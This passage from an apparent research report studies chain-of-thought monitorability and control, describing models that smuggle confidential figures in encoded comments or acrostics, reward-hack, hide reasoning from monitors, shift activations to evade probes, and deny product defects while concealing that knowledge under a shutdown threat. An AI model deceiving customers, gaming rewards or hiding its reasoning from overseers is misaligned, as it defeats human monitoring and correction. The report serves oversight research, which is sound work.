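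On a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. This mismatch remained on this test even with longer reasoning.

Astra's higher scores for actions are partly a good sign, because on two tests its final answers mentioned the hint or opinion more often. On another test, however, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding what it did. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures while doing an assigned task, but Astra usually put them in conspicuously encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

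OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating between capital and lower-case letters throughout. Sol switched from prose to symbols and still failed to comply.

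A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it, so a sharp rise in controllability is a reason to measure monitor recall again soon. But controllability can't replace that measurement. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the control task and the monitorability test. Low controllability doesn't guarantee safety either, because direct pressure on the chain of thought could still make it less monitorable, as OpenAI pointed out before Astra's release.

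Astra's results also show why the flag rate q needs careful interpretation in production. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, using simulated tools, and had a monitor rate the severity of any misbehaviour. Serious flags fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better behaviour, and it probably is. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so part of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

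Suppose the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour. If it caught only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely for serious cases, such as deleting cloud data without permission, because the actions themselves are incriminating. The conclusion that Astra misbehaved less often is less secure for milder misbehaviour. Flags for milder misbehaviour fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and reward hacking was among the categories that declined. A drop in recall from 80% to 56% would be enough to explain that fall, and a reward hack that looks like tidy code is hard to recognise from actions alone.

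Auditing unflagged attempts from both models would answer the question better than any further comparison of flags. At these rates, an audit would be practical for the milder categories, but serious misbehaviour is so rare that a random sample of a few thousand attempts would probably contain only a handful of cases.

### A fall without a known penalty

Nobody has shown that Astra's training penalised it for what it wrote in its chain of thought, and OpenAI is fairly confident that the training included no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. So Astra only partly matches the 2025 experiment.

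| | Penalised agent, 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two agents during training | Two released models |
| Monitor | Missed almost all the remaining cheating | Scored lower on most tests of the chain of thought |
| Behaviour | Cheating became rarer but continued | Misbehaviour continued in tests, while flags in simulated use fell |
| Penalty on the chain of thought | Yes | No significant one known |

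The argument for treating the two alike is that an undetected hack does the same damage whatever the reason the model didn't mention it. The definition of obfuscation used here also doesn't mention a penalty, and Astra's euphemisms for its workarounds may meet that definition.

The counterargument is that much of the reasoning missing from Astra's chain of thought may be missing for a different reason. Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. If Astra can plan a hack internally, it doesn't need to write the plan down. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with this ability and, unlike in earlier models, increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

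The chain of thought may also have been under pressure even if no penalty on it is known. Penalties on outputs can spill over into the reasoning. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a model could inherit uninformative reasoning from an older one whose chains of thought a grader had seen. Redwood considers both routes plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading. Searching the reward code for access to the chain of thought would not detect either route.

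A team in this position can distinguish between the explanations by running the same planted-loophole tasks on checkpoints from throughout the run. If the model could already hack without written reasoning before recall fell, a reduced need for that reasoning is a weak explanation for the fall. If recall fell just as the model gained that ability, and fell equally for hacks and for harmless choices that the monitor also had to predict, growing ability is a more likely cause than selective hiding. If recall fell only for hacks, that would suggest some pressure that the team has not yet identified.

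The alarm rule's fixed minimum for baseline recall should also carry over from one model to the next, as the comparison between Astra and Sol shows. Otherwise a team could lower the minimum to suit a new model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises, but it hasn't published a number for that limit.

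## Responding when the alarm sounds

When a recall alarm goes off during a training run, the team has to check that the fall in recall is real, suspend the monitor penalty, find the last checkpoint with normal recall and repair the scoring. It then has to choose between continuing from that checkpoint and starting again. Of these steps, only repairing the scoring has direct experimental support.

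| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Confirm the fall with fresh labels | Statistical reasoning |
| Suspend the monitor penalty | Judgement: experiments show that a penalty can lower recall, but not that removing it brings recall back |
| Find the last checkpoint with normal recall | Judgement, with some evidence that evasion starts well before the end of a run |
| Repair the scoring flaw | Experiments |
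| Return to the checkpoint or retrain | Judgement: nobody seems to have compared the two |

### Confirming the fall

The hacks that set off an alarm tend to make recall look lower than it is, because an alarm is most likely when misses happen to cluster. In the filled-in alarm rule above, the monitor caught 36 of the 53 hacks in audits 3 to 6, or 68%, but its true recall may have been somewhat higher. The team should therefore sample new attempts from the same checkpoint and label them without seeing the monitor's verdicts.

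Thirty confirmed hacks are usually enough to tell a recall of 70% from one of 90%. If the team requires at least seven misses to confirm a fall, it will wrongly confirm one 2.6% of the time when recall is still 90%, and overlook one 16% of the time when recall has fallen to 70%. At the 12% hack rate of audit 6, finding thirty hacks takes about 250 attempts. Finding fewer than seven misses justifies resuming the run, but with more frequent audits in case the test overlooked a real fall.

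The team should also recheck the old labels. If three of the five misses in audit 6 were actually honest attempts, the running sum would have ended at 6.4, below its limit of 7. The team should also rerun the current monitor on saved hacks to check whether the monitor has changed. If it has, the team needs to fix the monitor, not the model.

It makes sense to pause training during these checks. If recall really has fallen, every further step rewards hacks that the monitor misses.

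### Suspending the penalty

After the suspension, the monitor should go on scoring attempts, but its flags should no longer affect the reward. The model then has no incentive to either hide or describe a hack, so recall may well stay low. No published experiment seems to have tested this by switching off a penalty partway through a run. Anwar and colleagues saw the monitor's accuracy fall on BigMath and Lean4 even in runs that never had a penalty.

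Hacking may also increase, because the penalty was probably discouraging some of it. The team should keep the affected tasks out of training until it fixes their scoring.

### Finding the last checkpoint with normal recall

In a CUSUM test, the usual estimate of when a change began is the last time the sum was zero. In the example, the sum was last zero at audit 2, 80 steps before the alarm.

One audit is weak evidence that a checkpoint is sound. The monitor caught 16 of 18 hacks in audit 2, which is consistent with recall from 65% to 99%. The team still has the checkpoint and can collect new attempts from it. About 560 attempts would yield 100 hacks, and if the monitor caught 90 of those, the range would narrow to between 82% and 95%.

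The rate of quiet hacks should also be no higher than in the control run. In the probe experiments by Wong and colleagues, the first hacks to spread were ones the probe had always missed, so the problem may already have started at a checkpoint with acceptable recall. If the rate is higher than in the control, the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Repairing the scoring flaw

In 2025 the hacking rate in one of OpenAI's runs dropped after each of two manual patches. In a more controlled comparison, Wong and colleagues trained the same model on the same coding problems with the loophole closed, and it learned to solve far more of them than models trained with the loophole open and a judge penalty. The penalised models ended only slightly better than the untrained one. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring can't replace careful task design.

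The team can test a repair by running saved attempts through the new scoring and checking that confirmed hacks lose their reward and honest solutions keep it. Keeping a copy of the flawed task outside training also helps, because the team can't measure recall on a kind of hack that no longer works anywhere.

A repair removes the reason to use one hack. Nobody has shown that it also brings back the reasoning that the model stopped writing.

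### Returning or retraining

Returning to a checkpoint usually wastes less training than starting again. If the alarm sounds at step 800 and recall was last normal at step 600, the team loses 200 steps by returning to step 600, rather than all 800.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint only delays the undetected hacking, though, if the loophole is still open. In the earlier illustration, undetected hacks started at 1% of attempts, their odds doubled every 50 steps, and the rate passed 5% after 119 steps. A team that can't repair the scoring should remove the affected tasks before it resumes from any checkpoint.

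Wong and colleagues came closest to testing retraining. They trained a probe on hacks from three finished runs, then reran the same three seeds with a penalty from that probe. The model didn't start hacking in any of the reruns, and its activations didn't shift to evade the probe. On new seeds, as described earlier, hacking stayed low but the activations did shift. What a team learns from a failed run can therefore protect the next one, though the protection was complete only when the seeds were the same. Wong and colleagues think such reruns are probably too expensive for most production training.

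Returning to an earlier checkpoint is reasonable if it has normal recall and no excess of quiet hacks. Retraining makes more sense if no checkpoint passes both tests, or if the team has reason to think the baseline was already obfuscated.

### Keeping the alarm from becoming a training target

The alarm isn't part of the reward, but a team can still train against it by how it chooses between training runs. Suppose the team tries ten reward settings and keeps the one that doesn't set off the alarm. The resulting model may describe its hacks openly, but it may also be honest only on the tasks used for the alarm, or have switched to a hack that the labelling program doesn't recognise.

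Choosing checkpoints this way has a similar problem. Suppose true recall has fallen to 80% at each of the last four checkpoints. The team tests the monitor on 20 hacks from each and accepts the latest checkpoint where it caught at least 18. Each checkpoint has a 21% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 60% chance that at least one passes and the team returns to a model that is already damaged.

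To limit this, the team can reserve a set of tasks, with their own kinds of loophole, and monitors that it has never used for rewards, thresholds or choosing between models. It picks a checkpoint using the ordinary tasks, then tests only that checkpoint on the reserved ones. If the team collects 100 hacks there and requires the monitor to catch at least 85, a checkpoint on which the monitor's recall is 80% passes only 13% of the time, while one on which it is 90% passes 96% of the time. Each time a checkpoint fails and the team chooses another, the reserved set influences the choice, so it needs replacing after a few rounds.

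In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues followed this order on a small scale. They compared several settings for a repair method using the monitor's recall and false-positive rate during training, picked one, and only then tested it on 192 problems the model had not trained on. Recall rose from 24.6% during training to 37.4% on the new problems, and the false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The chosen setting still worked on the new problems, but the test used the same kind of loophole and the same monitor.

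Reserved monitors give less protection than reserved tasks. In the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, the training judge's accuracy fell, and judges not used in training showed most of the same drop. The team therefore can't treat a reserved monitor's verdict as a label, and still has to measure that monitor's recall against hacks that a program or a person has confirmed.

Mutual information looked like a possible early warning, but when Anwar and colleagues added it to the reward, its rank correlation with the monitor's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.35 on MBPP and from 0.87 to 0.04 on BigMath. That may be partly because the accuracy stayed high, leaving less variation to track. Even so, a team that rewards mutual information shouldn't also rely on it as an alarm.

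### Rewarding informative reasoning

Rewarding chains of thought that help predict the model's output is one of the better-tested remedies. Anwar and colleagues added this reward while keeping the task reward and the monitor penalty. The model gradually stopped hacking on MBPP and never started on BigMath. In both environments, the monitor's final accuracy was close to its accuracy in reference runs, which used true labels to reward the model whenever the monitor was right.

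The results on Lean4 were less clear-cut. The monitor stayed more accurate than without the extra reward, and the model hacked much less but didn't stop. Mutual information and accuracy were already only weakly related in this environment, which probably limited the reward's effect.

A language model also rated the final chains of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely they contain the reasoning behind the output.

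| Environment | Coverage with the monitor penalty | Coverage with the penalty and the mutual-information reward |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| BigMath | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Lean4 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

The BigMath row shows that such ratings can mislead. Coverage was already 3.27 with the penalty alone, although the monitor's accuracy in those runs was only 6.4%. The chains of thought looked complete to the rater too. Legibility ratings were above 3.9 everywhere, so they couldn't distinguish the obfuscated models either.

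The obvious way to cheat on this reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested for this by training the open model GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a prompt explaining that predictable answers earn more reward. The answer appeared at least twice in 55.1% of chains of thought, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt. But a judge found that the model explicitly tried to exploit the reward in only about 1% of attempts, and the mutual-information estimate rose only modestly.

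Encoded reasoning is a more serious weakness, because the model estimates the mutual information itself and can read text that a monitor can't. In the equations environment, where the reward explicitly encouraged fooling the monitor, the remedy worked fully in one of five runs with a 3-billion-parameter model. In three others, the model still fooled the monitor part of the time, and in the fifth it developed the undecodable reasoning described earlier. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the monitor still misjudged 80% of the chains of thought until the researchers warned it about missing steps. The warning and the remedy together restored nearly all of the monitor's accuracy. Having another model estimate the mutual information might discourage encoded reasoning, but Anwar and colleagues haven't tried it.

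The reward was present from the start in all these runs, so they show that it can prevent obfuscation but not whether it can reverse obfuscation after an alarm.

### Penalising or dropping flagged attempts

A team that keeps using a monitor in training has to decide what happens when the monitor flags an attempt. Wong and colleagues compared a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and dropping flagged attempts from training. They also varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged attempts.

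The larger the average penalty was relative to the rest of the reward, the fewer runs ended up hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. But in runs with probes, larger relative penalties also went with more learned evasion, although that correlation, given earlier, was much weaker. The strongest combination, a proportional penalty at double weight, made 40% of runs collapse into returning only wrong answers.

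In runs with probes, dropping flagged attempts eliminated the activation shifts, which makes sense because the model gets no negative reward to avoid. The model still learned to hack, using hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning and that kept earning full reward. In runs with language-model judges, dropping flagged attempts had no benefit.

The predictability of a monitor's mistakes may matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors with similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern to exploit. They estimate that against the 90% monitor, a hack received an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

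The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other environments, using easier problems, monitors that flagged more readily, and either a stronger judge or a probe that discarded attempts.

| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Redesigned probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Redesigned judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Redesigned probe | −9 points |
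| Biographies | Redesigned judge | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance dropped by at most 1.2 points. On biographies, the redesigned judge suppressed hacking completely, while the original judge had not reduced it at all. But for the biography probe, using easier problems and dropping attempts made results slightly worse.

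None of these models wrote a chain of thought, so the results support well-designed monitoring of outputs but don't show that penalizing reasoning would be safe with a better monitor.

### Recovery training

*Monitorability Is Trainable* examines whether training can repair a model that already obfuscates. The method drops the task reward and the monitor penalty and rewards only mutual information, concentrating on the least informative chains of thought. A constraint limits how much the model can change the output it produces from a given chain of thought, which discourages it from giving old phrases new private meanings.

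Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models. One had been trained to shorten its chains of thought, and a language model then rated them less complete and readable. On science questions, the method's looser setting reversed 56% of the drop in ratings while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Another was the MBPP checkpoint whose monitor had flagged only 9 of 663 hacks.

The remaining test used a model from Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) that learned to obfuscate its reasoning without any reward on that reasoning. The model plays a customer-support agent for a fictional company and has internal records of product defects. Training on synthetic documents first taught it to deny those defects to customers. Further documents described a monitor that reads chains of thought and a threat of shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. The model kept denying defects, but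 its reasoning now focused on whether a public advisory existed and avoided stating that it knew of a defect.

Anwar and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-OSS-120B but not with Qwen3-32B or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so not every model picks up the behaviour this way. They trained the obfuscating model on 800 scenarios for 700 steps and tested it on 200 others, with four attempts at each. For the support agent, misbehaviour in the table means an explicit denial, measured as a share of attempts where a defect existed. The last column was calculated for this report from the other figures.

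| | Misbehaviour | Monitor recall | False positives | Undetected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| MBPP, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |
| MBPP, after, without the constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
| Support agent, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Support agent, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 0.8% | 2% |

In scenarios that produced denials both before and after the training, the monitor's recall on the support agent rose from 38.6% to 92.6%. The overall rise therefore did not happen only because the agent stopped lying in the scenarios that were hardest to monitor.

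On MBPP, the model trained without the constraint solved only 20.7% of problems honestly, compared with 48.6% for the constrained model. The unconstrained model looks better in the table, but many of its hacks had become ordinary wrong answers.

Much of the improvement came from the repaired model hacking less, not from it describing the same hacks more openly. When the original MBPP model had to continue from the repaired model's chains of thought, it solved 47.6% of problems, almost as many as the repaired model itself. The repaired model had learned to write reasoning that leads to genuine solutions.

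A team that repairs a model still has to decide when to stop. The support agent's denials reached a low of 14.1% at step 500, then climbed to 24.5% by step 700 while recall kept rising. The final figure has a standard error of 11.2 points, so the increase may be noise, but a team that watched only recall wouldn't have noticed it.

Recovery training isn't yet a substitute for returning to a clean checkpoint when the alarm sounds. The repaired MBPP model's recall of 37.4% is far below the 80% that the alarm rule requires before a penalty may start. The original GPT-OSS-120B, before it saw any of the documents, denied defects in only 0.7% of attempts, so a team with that checkpoint would have done better on this measure by returning to it. Recovery training is more useful when no clean checkpoint exists, but nobody has tested whether its gains last through further reinforcement learning or renewed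 pressure from a monitor.

### Whether to train against monitors at all

Based on its 2025 experiment, OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure on frontier models' chains of thought, partly because it doubts that a small gain in capability justifies losing an effective way to monitor the model. The penalised agent in that experiment solved somewhat more tasks honestly. For developers who want to show users presentable reasoning, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the text and leaving the original alone.

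The penalised runs on MBPP, BigMath and Lean4 support that advice, since the monitor did worse with the penalty than without it in all three. The counterargument is that the outcome depends on how the training is designed. Some of Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector runs produced honest models when the detector's recall was high enough, and Wong and colleagues' redesigned monitors suppressed hacking that the original monitors had failed to stop.

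In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to be easier to monitor. They built pairs of tasks that differ by one addition to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or a reason to deceive, and tested three training methods. In one, a copy of the model is privately instructed to explain how the addition affects its answer, and the model learns from the copy's responses without seeing the instructions. Another uses reinforcement learning with rewards from language-model judges. In the third, the model writes its own responses and learns from a privately instructed teacher's feedback on them. Monitoring scores generally improved with all three.

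Some of these improvements are uncertain because the standard score is only an upper limit on the monitor's recall for answers that the addition caused. Fu and colleagues also derive a lower limit. Let R be the smallest share of the target answers that the addition must have caused, and t the share of all target answers that the monitor flags. Recall on the caused answers lies between (t + R − 1)/R and t/R, with both limits kept between 0% and 100%. If R is 80% and t is 60%, recall is between 50% and 75%. If training lowers both R and t to 50%, the range becomes 0% to 100%, so the upper limit rises by 25 points even though the monitor may now detect none of the caused answers. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, the upper-limit score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-limit score fell by 6.22.

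OpenAI's advice still largely holds despite these results, because they come from a different kind of training. OpenAI penalised reasoning that revealed a hack, so the model could get more reward by writing less about the hack. With the mutual-information reward and the methods of Fu and colleagues, the model scores higher when its reasoning reveals more, while Wong and colleagues penalised outputs. However, MacDermott and colleagues found that directly rewarding a model for being easy to monitor did not reliably help.

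After a confirmed alarm, a better-designed monitor is therefore not a good enough reason to restore a penalty on the chain of thought. A team that still needs a penalty should apply it to actions and outputs, using a strong judge that flags readily. It should also keep auditing the reasoning, because training pressure on outputs can also affect the reasoning. Training a copy of the model to reason more informatively is worth trying, but the team should release that copy only if it passes the reserved tests.
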